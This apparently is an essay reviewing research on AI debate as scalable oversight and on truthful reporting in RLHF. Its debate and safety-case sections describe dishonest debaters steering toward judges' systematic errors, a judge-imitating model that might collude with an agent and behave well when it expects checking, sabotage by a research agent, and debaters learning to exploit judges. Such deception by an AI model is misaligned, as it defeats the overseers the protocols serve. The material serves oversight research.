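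Zhang and colleagues used a second language model in place of the human in their simulations, so they have no estimate of human accuracy. The second model didn't follow the prescribed checks or the threshold. In one pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted without revision 15 percent of the false initial answers and 67 percent of the true ones. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 32 percent of the false answers and 25 percent of the true ones.

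### When a liar can choose the question

Suppose a debate can end on any of 10,000 final questions, and people misjudge 1 percent of them. If the protocol picked the final question at random, one debate in 100 would end on a misjudged question. But a debater who helps choose the path to the final question can look for one that people misjudge, so the error rate could be higher than 1 percent.

For example, suppose a debate has four turns with ten options each. Alice is lying and takes the first and third turns, while Bob takes the second and fourth. Alice can force a win if she has an opening move that lets her answer each of Bob's ten replies so that all ten of his final moves lead to misjudged questions. This takes only 10 × 10 = 100 misjudged questions out of 10,000, or 1 percent. With six turns, 1,000 misjudged questions out of a million could be enough, or 0.1 percent. Mistakes won't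 usually fall in the worst possible places, but systematic mistakes tend to cluster by subject, and training rewards a debater for finding the clusters.

Asking more people helps only with mistakes that most people don't make. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. If three people each have an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, their majority answer is wrong 0.7 percent of the time. But if 60 percent of people share a misconception, the majority answer is wrong 65 percent of the time with three people and 98 percent of the time with 101.

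Li and colleagues' protocol makes steering harder because Bob picks each branch at random. They assume that the judge never errs. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, extends their bound to a judge who does. In the last section's example, a lying Alice has to defend a false final claim in at least 1 in 64 runs, or 1.6 percent. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1 percent of the final questions she sees.

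- If her mistakes are random, they affect true and false claims alike. An honest Alice loses 1 percent of runs and a lying Alice loses at least 2.5 percent. About 800 runs are enough to tell them apart 95 percent of the time.
- If her mistakes are systematic, they may all fall on the false claims that Alice has to defend. A lying Alice might then lose only 0.6 percent of runs, while an honest Alice might lose 1 percent. No number of runs can reliably tell them apart.

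To tell them apart in the systematic case, the judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 0.8 percent of the questions she sees, however Alice splits her claims. Because Alice can choose splits that lead to the judge's weak spots, an error rate measured on ordinary questions may be too low. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that AI systems are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers' record with human work may not predict how well they review AI work.

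### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

A debate replaces a much larger computation, in which people answer every possible final question and the answers are combined. If people's systematic errors would make even that computation give the wrong result, a debate that reproduces it will too. Irving describes this as a failure that comes before the debate protocol has any effect.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate begins, Bob fixes a rule for rejecting at most a fraction ε of questions. If a rejected question comes up, Bob can write the answer himself.

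Bob could reject exactly the questions that people misjudge, so a lying Alice can no longer win because of their mistakes. But he could also reject questions that people answer correctly. So if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

In the example with 10,000 questions, an allowance of 1 percent lets Bob reject 100. This defeats a lying Alice who relies on 100 misjudged questions, but it also defeats an honest Alice. She has ten options on each of her two turns, so Bob needs only one rejected question for each of the 100 combinations. The rule makes the debate safer but also rejects more true claims, and it is useful only when true claims have arguments that don't depend on so few questions. Wei Dai raised a similar worry in a comment on Irving's proposal. The questions relevant to any one claim may be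 a tiny fraction of all possible questions, in which case Bob could reject every relevant question.

The organiser also has to decide which set of questions the error rate refers to. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into that 1 percent. She can see which questions come up in debates by watching the trained debaters, but she may not know the range of questions people normally encounter. Whichever set she chooses, she still has to assume the error rate.

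Bob's rule also has to cover every possible question, which makes it too large to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The organiser can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular question, and she resets him each time so that his answers stay consistent. She tests him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, because he must know which questions to reject before the debate reaches them.

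Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answer to compare with. Irving replied that, for some questions, the organiser could compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. This would give an estimate, but it would miss any mistake that the experts also make. Another option he gave was to raise ε until the AI system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This would find the most protection that still allows useful progress, but it would not measure how often people are wrong, and Irving calls the option less than ideal.

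Later protocols have not solved the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list protection against systematic human error as future work for prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues still treat human judgment as a fixed oracle.

### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works. The argument assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people have to judge.

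Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. This is reasonable for training, where a single wrong verdict is one signal among many. But when an organiser has to accept or reject a single claim, a random error can still lead her to the wrong decision.

In their sketch, a model imitates the human judge, so the assumption is that people's systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating people are both limited. The company could test people with trial debates in mathematics, where it can check the answers, but the results might not apply to subjects where it can't. There, it could look for known biases but could miss unknown ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point to one habit to test for, in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the AI system.

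Testing the imitation is easier in principle, because the company can compare the model's verdicts with people's. But a model with aims of its own might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent, and behave well whenever it expects a comparison. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that the model isn't capable of this, but they are unsure whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable model.

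Even with a good measurement, the company would have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by choosing a setting where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. They exclude questions about values, where they expect more bias, and treat every remaining error as the worst possible one. They still expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

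### True evidence with a slant

A debater can also influence the judge even when every statement is true and her verdict is right. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater who also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can win with true evidence that points to poor maintenance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that debate allows this because many arguments can win and the rules reward them all equally.

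Holland and colleagues study a simple form of the problem in the version of doubly-efficient debate that works with probabilities. Both debaters work from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies in Alice's estimates. Alice can therefore shift all her estimates slightly up to hint at one thing, or slightly down to hint at another. They prove that small enough shifts barely change her chance of winning, while the information the shifts carry grows with the number of steps.

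These shifts have to stay below about 0.04 percentage points, even for the most stable computations that the theorem covers. The information grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, and for a shift of that size, this product reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't show whether the effect would matter in a debate of realistic length.

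Bob can partly remedy this by also challenging the average error over a series of recent estimates. With a series of 100, he can detect a steady shift about ten times smaller than he could with a single estimate, though the judge has more work to do. This doesn't help with the choice of evidence in the bridge example. Buhl and colleagues similarly warn that debates about whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss statements that are true but misleading.

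The theorem measures how much a debate reveals about the side issue, whether or not the judge notices or believes it. An experimenter could test whether judges do by showing people different selections of true evidence, all supporting the same correct verdict, and then asking what they believe about the bridge's maintenance. The experimenter would have to know which side issue to ask about, and a debater with a hidden aim has no reason to disclose it.

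## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Since 2022, several teams have measured how often people pick the true answer after a debate. Most of them compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters give the adviser the true answer about half the time and a false one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. In all of these experiments the judge has to pick the answer she believes is true, so none of them tests the strict rule of Barnes and colleagues, under which a debater caught in a false statement loses.

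### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The earliest studies found that debate didn't help judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022) asked people who knew a long text to argue for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. Parrish and colleagues (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022) then added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) got a better result with human debaters who could quote from a story hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. With AI debaters, the two methods did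 not detectably differ (78 and 80 percent), partly because the AI systems quoted less than half as much of the story and were poor at defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the hidden-story design with stronger AI debaters. People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 78 percent with consultancy and 88 percent with debate. The team trained 30 judges, and these figures come from the 21 it kept for agreeing most with one another and giving the best explanations.

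When the judge can't read the text, debate looks better than it might be elsewhere. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story lied about her age. The judge can only guess until a debater quotes a line in which the character admits it. In the study by Khan and colleagues, software also confirmed which quotations came from the story. The judge's accuracy then rises because a debater found the evidence, which a search tool might have done as well. This doesn't show that debate made the judge better at weighing evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the text.

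Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, looked for the same benefit in other subjects, including mathematics, coding and logic, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, and even then it did not beat giving the judge that text. Kenton and colleagues add that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

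### Judges who already have an opinion

Two later studies replaced the story with questions about the real world, on which judges already had beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged several claims from a set of 121, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. People with mainstream views can easily get such claims wrong. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds.

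Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancy sessions. The advantage of debate was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, among sceptics. The difference between the groups was not significant in a model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person (p = 0.13), so these results don't show that debate works better for one group than for the other.

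In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and exascale computing. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy session. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser.

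A participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. She then chose between two specific claims, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. After three rounds of debate over these claims, she chose again.

The team used answers to the general question to balance each condition between people who started with a true belief and people who started with a false one. When a condition had too many of one kind, a script removed some of their responses at random. Including both kinds meant the experiment could detect when debate misled people as well as when it corrected them. However, the averages describe a constructed mixture, and a public with more accurate beliefs might gain less.

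Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered questions about the same claims, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no detectable change.

A significant gain with debate and none with consultancy does not by itself show that debate is better. The balancing was also imperfect, since the consultancy group had 48 people with true general beliefs and 32 with false ones. That group's accuracy on the specific claims started ten points above the debate group's and ended nine points below it, but a simple test of the final difference gives a p-value of about 0.25. The changes in accuracy favour debate more clearly than the final figures do, though the debate group also had more room to improve.

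The results for people who started with a false general belief are even less certain. Their accuracy on the specific claims rose from 20 percent before a debate to 44 percent after it, which is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy among people who started with a true belief rose from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change is statistically significant after correction.

### Keeping a right answer and finding one

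The two studies agree closely on where debate and consultancy differ. The table converts their percentages into counts. For the study by Rahman and colleagues, it includes only people with mainstream views, because sceptics behaved similarly under both procedures.

| Study and procedure | Started right and switched to the wrong answer | Started wrong and switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
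| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often in consultancy as in debate. Debate did better because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. In the consultancy sessions of Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 46 of 76 sessions when the adviser argued against them, but in only 6 of 68 when the adviser agreed with them. A second debater probably helps mainly by giving judges some reason to doubt a persuasive case for a falsehood.

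Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects a judge's wider view of a topic or only her answer to the debated question. Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which is not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as when people answered about the debated claim. But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are consistent with both a full carry-over and none.

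### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three judges who had separately read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer before and after reading. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. With votes weighted by the judges' stated confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains have a corrected p-value of 0.028.

Weighted voting reached the highest accuracy of any procedure with human judges in the study, but its gains are weaker evidence for voting than they appear. The groups existed only in the analysis and consisted of judges whose individual results had already been counted, so the gains do not independently confirm that debate works. Weighting by confidence raised the number of correct groups by two both before and after the debate. In the conditions the groups were drawn from, about 59 percent of individual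 judges were correct after the debate. Voting therefore added perhaps four to seven points, roughly what one would expect from a majority vote of three people who are each right slightly more often than not.

Conversation did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, which was not a significant gain after correction, and after the discussion their accuracy was 62.2 percent. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another condition, each person chatted with two language models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which was not a significant change, and confidence again rose by five points.

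### Rhetoric and the verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a debater can win votes through presentation alone. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has very large pockets. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect. The judge read only the debate, not the story, and had to say which debater accused the real culprit.

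The team produced 68 dialogues, four of which were plain debates. In each of the other 64, one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric: framing the case around early facts, speaking at greater length, using flawed reasoning, or using technical-sounding language. The side accusing the culprit used the rhetoric in half of these 64 dialogues, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. Each of the 369 people in the analysis judged one dialogue.

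Overall, the rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with the largest for greater length. No single kind had a statistically significant effect, because only about 75 people judged each, and there is no evidence that their effects differ.

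The figure of 8.6 points comes from a model that assumes rhetoric helps both sides equally. In the raw data, 67 percent of judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used the rhetoric, and 50 percent did when the second speaker used it. That comparison is fairly solid, with nearly 150 people in each group. But in the plain debates 71 percent chose the first speaker, so the rhetoric appears not to have helped the first speaker. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, too few to tell whether the rhetoric really helps one side more than the other.

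Liu and colleagues also selected dialogues in which the rhetoric swayed language models. Six models judged each dialogue, and the team regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away. The same rhetoric might therefore sway people less in ordinary use. A debater trained to win might sway them more, because training could select for persuasive rhetoric over many more attempts, using verdicts from the judges it had to persuade.

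The rhetoric supported the truth as often as the lie, so the shift isn't evidence about accuracy. Judges were right about 51 percent of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, which is no better than guessing between two suspects. They were right 63 percent of the time when the true accusation came first and 41 percent when it came second, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking first from the difficulty of the stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts in writing, 72 and 66 percent were right in the two stories where the true accusation came first, and 51 and 29 percent in the two where it came second.

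Few judges recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49 percent of those who had read a plain one. Only 30 percent could name the side that used the rhetoric. These judges had sided with it less often than the others (48 versus 63 percent), but their verdicts were no more accurate about who the culprit was. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them from it, or judges may be more willing to call a debater biased after ruling against that debater.

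### How strongly AI systems persuade

The most direct measurements of how much AI systems can persuade people come from conversations without an opponent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, an AI model or a person tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something else did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

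The advantage seems to come from how much the models write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did as well as debaters who had received further coaching.

These were matters of opinion, so the experiments don't show whether people moved towards the truth. With only one persuader in each conversation, they also resemble consultancy more than debate. Even so, they suggest that experiments with human debaters, which Irving and Askell proposed, probably underestimate how persuasive an AI debater can be. The studies that used AI debaters often limited the length of each argument, to 150 words for Khan and colleagues and 100 for Carro and colleagues, so their results may not hold for debaters without a word limit.

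### Confidence and expertise

An organiser who can't check verdicts might rely on the most confident judges. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61 percent of a pooled group of judges were right after a debate, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Michael and colleagues found a smaller difference with human debaters. Verdicts given with at least 95 percent confidence were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent overall.

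In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the 107 judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the debater who used rhetoric, though this result is barely significant (p = 0.048). The studies' results may differ because a misleading case makes people sure of the wrong answer. If so, confidence is least useful in the debates where a dishonest debater argues best.

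The procedure also affects judges' confidence. When Carro and colleagues tested consultancy, participants' confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but that their stated probabilities were more accurate after debate. The judges' Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always saying 50 percent would score 0.25, so stated confidence was only slightly informative after debate and misleading after consultancy.

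Liu and colleagues asked people how much experience they had of judging or taking part in debates, and how familiar they were with detective stories and with the kind of rhetoric in their dialogue. None of these was associated with higher accuracy either. People who knew detective stories well were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for people who hardly knew them. That difference is barely statistically significant and is one of many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

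Some people may be much better judges than others. In the study by Michael and colleagues, each judge in the better half was right in at least 90 percent of human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36. Picking the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill, because some were lucky. But it is probably better to choose judges by their past accuracy than by how expert they say they are.

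### Language models in place of the judge

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges instead, but models and people judge differently. When Rahman and colleagues gave a model the same debates that people had judged, its verdict matched the person's in 68 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Giving the model the person's background and beliefs did not improve the match, but it did make the model more accurate than people, at up to 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

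Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent but did not help most other models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. Many of the facts were probably already in these models' training data, so a debate could add little. Results from model judges are therefore weak evidence about human judges.

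Elasky and colleagues used a model as the judge, with one model proposing an answer to a coding or logic problem and a second criticising it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less after seeing the criticism. It summarised the criticism instead of testing whether it was correct. Human judges might also check less after hearing from an expert, but none of the experiments with people measured how much the judges checked.

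### Why the judges went wrong

A wrong verdict can come from any of the four departures in Dana's auction: a wrong incentive, a failure of recognition, a slip or a systematic error. Readers can't distinguish these causes by accuracy alone, so they need the other data each team recorded.

Most teams removed careless judges. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and dropped those who finished too fast or failed a question about an uncontroversial detail. Liu and colleagues paid judges $4.50 plus a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict, made them wait before opening each new turn, and excluded 29 for reading implausibly fast. These results therefore describe judges who at least read the debate, and raters hired without such checks would probably do worse.

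Liu and colleagues give the best evidence on whether judges misunderstand the task. Before starting, judges had to state correctly that their task was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit. They all did a practice round with feedback. The team then classified 242 written explanations of verdicts. In 155 of them, the judge was trying to work out who did it. In another 46, the judge looked for clues beyond those in the story, and in 28 the judge mixed finding the culprit with rating the arguments. In only 13 did the judge consider just the quality of the arguments, as if the task were to pick the better debater. None of these approaches was clearly linked to accuracy. Misunderstanding the task probably wasn't the main reason for the errors, although a third of the judges gave no explanation.

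The other studies provide less evidence about whether judges understood how to use the debate. Carro and colleagues' attention check shows only that participants read it. Rahman and colleagues collected written justifications, but their main analysis classifies the debaters' methods of persuasion, not the judges' reasoning. Khan and colleagues' judges had been trained and selected, so they are the least likely to have misunderstood. They were also the most accurate human judges of AI debaters, but they could rely on verified quotations, so their training may not be the reason.

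Random slips would pull a judge's accuracy towards 50 percent but never below it, so they can't explain the worst results. In *The Missing Briefcase*, one of the detective stories, only 29 percent of the judges who explained their verdicts had chosen the culprit, so most of them made the same mistake. The explanations for the necklace story show how that can happen. Thirteen judges reasoned mainly from who had the opportunity to steal the necklace, and only two of them were right. Many of the thirteen pointed to the colonel's large pockets and overlooked the heel marks. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right.

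These look like systematic errors by judges who followed their instructions, but the debaters may be partly responsible. A careful judge will still go wrong if the honest debater omits the decisive clue or explains it badly, and none of these studies cleanly separates judging errors from the effects of weak arguments. Giving the same transcripts to experienced judges would help distinguish them. If those judges also chose the wrong suspect, the debate would more likely be at fault.

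### Debaters that nobody trained against the judge

In all of these experiments with AI debaters, the models were prompted to argue but not trained on their human judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues came closest to such training by having each debater write 16 drafts and using another model to pick the most persuasive. When models acted as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This is encouraging, but choosing among 16 drafts selects for persuasiveness less strongly than training would.

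Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debaters trained on a weaker model's verdicts became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

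## Reporting preferences and rewards truthfully

Labellers who compare or rate an AI system's outputs affect how it later treats everyone who uses it, whereas a judge's verdict settles only one debate. Most developers collect these comparisons and ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward reporting. They use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how much a person would value an output, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

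### From comparisons to behaviour

Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers are worth *r*(A) and *r*(B) to a labeller, the formula says that she picks A with probability

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

A rater choosing between two answers picks A half the time if she values them equally, 73 percent of the time if she values A one unit more, and 88 percent of the time if she values it two units more. Developers work backward from her choices. If she picks one kind of answer over another 73 percent of the time, they infer that she values it one unit more.

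The formula allows for random slips, but it treats any consistent pattern as a preference. If a labeller always picks the longer answer, the reward model is trained as if she values length, even if she had no time to read either answer or was trying to push the system in a direction she favours.

A labeller who cares how the system turns out may have a reason to misreport her rating. Suppose three people rate an answer from 1 to 5 and the developer takes the average. One thinks the answer deserves a 4 and expects the others to give it a 2 each. Reporting 4 would give an average of 2.67, while reporting 5 would give 3, which is closer to the rating she thinks is right.

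### A lie that pays

More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the least satisfied labeller as satisfied as possible. It gives an example with two labellers, two possible answers and two unnamed features, which could be brevity and politeness. Answer A scores ½ on both features. Answer B scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for politeness. One labeller, Maya, cares only about brevity, while the other, Noor, gives each feature a weight of ½.

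| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Maya | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to Noor | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Value to Maya if she lies | 0 | 3/4 |

If Maya and Noor both answer honestly, the lower of their two returns is 1/2 under A and 3/8 under B, so the method picks A. Maya can raise her return from 1/2 to 3/4 by answering the comparisons as if she disliked politeness as much as she likes brevity. A then seems worthless to her, so B has the higher minimum and the method picks B. Her lie lowers the return from 1/2 to 3/8 for Noor, the person the method was meant to protect.

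The example assumes the system always gives the same answer. If it could choose between A and B at random, Maya's lie would lead it to give B four times in seven. Her average return would then be about 0.64, still more than she gets by being honest.

Another method maximises the total of all reported values and caps the strength of each labeller's preferences. Suppose ten of eleven labellers like answer A, each at a tenth of the permitted strength. The eleventh gets nothing from A and almost nothing from B. But B has a great deal of some feature nobody cares about, such as numbered headings, and she claims to value it at full strength. This puts B just ahead, so the system learns to give an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone. Her report couldn't outweigh the others' if they felt strongly about A.

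The standard method, unlike either of these, pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this implicitly works like a Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Under this rule, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

### What a strategy-proof method costs

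Maya has an incentive to lie, so a clearer explanation of the method would only help her do it. The developer has to change how the method combines reports so that she can't gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such strategy-proof method with *k* labellers can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value in the worst case.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes is strategy-proof only if one fixed voter always decides. Suppose there are ten labellers and the first one decides. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while a second answer is worth almost 1 to all ten. She picks her favourite, for a total of about 1 instead of about 10. Choosing the decider at random doesn't help if the labellers each have a different favourite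 but share the same close second choice.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can adjust each feature independently, so that it can be as brief as it likes at any level of politeness. Their method then has four steps:

1. Estimate from each labeller's own comparisons how much weight she gives each feature.
2. Work out a margin of error for these estimates.
3. Take the median weight across labellers for each feature.
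4. Train the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, the system would push each feature up if its median weight was positive and down if it was negative. With an odd number of labellers, this is a majority vote on each feature. Honesty is a dominant strategy because a labeller who likes brevity can only hurt herself by voting against it, and exaggerating how much she likes it doesn't change the result.

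A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two labellers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and a third gives it −1. The median is 0.1, so the system uses the feature as much as possible, although the three weights sum to −0.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the system approaches the best possible system as labellers and comparisons are added, but their proof treats the median weight as approaching the average. That is reasonable when preferences are spread evenly around the average, but it fails in this example because with 3,000 labellers in the same proportions, the median would still be 0.1 and the average −0.27.

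In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, so honesty is only approximately optimal. A few noisy answers might make a labeller who slightly likes a feature appear to dislike it, and she can reduce this risk by exaggerating. The limit on what she can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Her comparisons also have to cover every way the system might behave, not just the best way, because a lie could lead to any of them.

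The data requirements grow quickly with the number of labellers. Part of the upper bound on lost quality is proportional to the number of labellers and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant, or about eight times as many in total. The real loss may be smaller than the bound.

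The assumption that features are independent is probably the biggest practical obstacle. It doesn't hold even for Maya and Noor, because the shorter of their two answers is also less polite.

### Would a labeller see that honesty is best?

A median can also combine simple ratings. Suppose three labellers rate an answer from 1 to 5, and the median becomes the final rating. One of them thinks the answer deserves a 4, and her preferences have a single peak, meaning that she likes a result less the further it is from 4 in either direction. The table shows the results if she reports 4 or 5.

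| Other two ratings | Result if she reports 4 | Result if she reports 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

Reporting 4 is never worse than reporting 5, and it is better when the others report 1 and 5. The same holds against every other false report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But it is not obviously dominant by Li's test, because the worst result of reporting 4 is a 1, while the best result of reporting 5 is a 4, exactly what she wants.

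Asking the labellers one at a time wouldn't help. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), Bade and Gonczarowski prove that no procedure makes median voting obviously strategy-proof (OSP) with three or more voters. Whatever the first voter to reveal anything about her preferences says, the result is 1 if the other two both want 1, and 4 if they both want 4, so the worst result she can get by being honest is always worse for her than the best she can get by lying.

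Many rules make honest reporting a dominant strategy when preferences have a single peak. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a class of them, the generalised medians, which Hervé Moulin identified in 1980. This class includes rules that always pick the lowest rating, the second lowest, or the rating at any other fixed position in the order. These rules also prevent groups of voters from gaining by lying together.

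Far fewer rules are obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Bade and Gonczarowski show that the only OSP rules that also respect unanimous votes are combinations of the minimum, the maximum and dictatorship. They call these rules "dictatorship with safeguards against extremism". One person chooses the result, but others can stop her from choosing something too extreme.

The minimum rule works much like an ascending auction. The organiser starts at 1 and asks each labeller whether to stop there. If nobody wants to stop, she moves on to 2, and so on. A labeller whose true rating is 4 loses nothing by continuing at 2, because the result will then be 2, 3 or 4, whereas stopping would make it 2.

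The minimum rule is much more vulnerable to mistakes than the median. Suppose each of three labellers has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly giving an answer a 1. At least one of them does so 14 percent of the time, which makes the minimum 1. The median becomes 1 only if at least two of them make the mistake, which happens 0.7 percent of the time. A developer might still choose the minimum for safety ratings, where a single serious objection should perhaps be enough to reject an output.

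The median may also be easier to understand than Li's test suggests. By Zhang's standard, a labeller can compare neighbouring ratings. Changing her report from 5 to 4 matters only when one of the other two labellers reports 5 and the other reports 4 or less. The result then changes from 5 to 4, so she only has to decide which of those two results she prefers. This may partly explain why menu descriptions helped in the median voting experiments.

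### Paying for accurate beliefs

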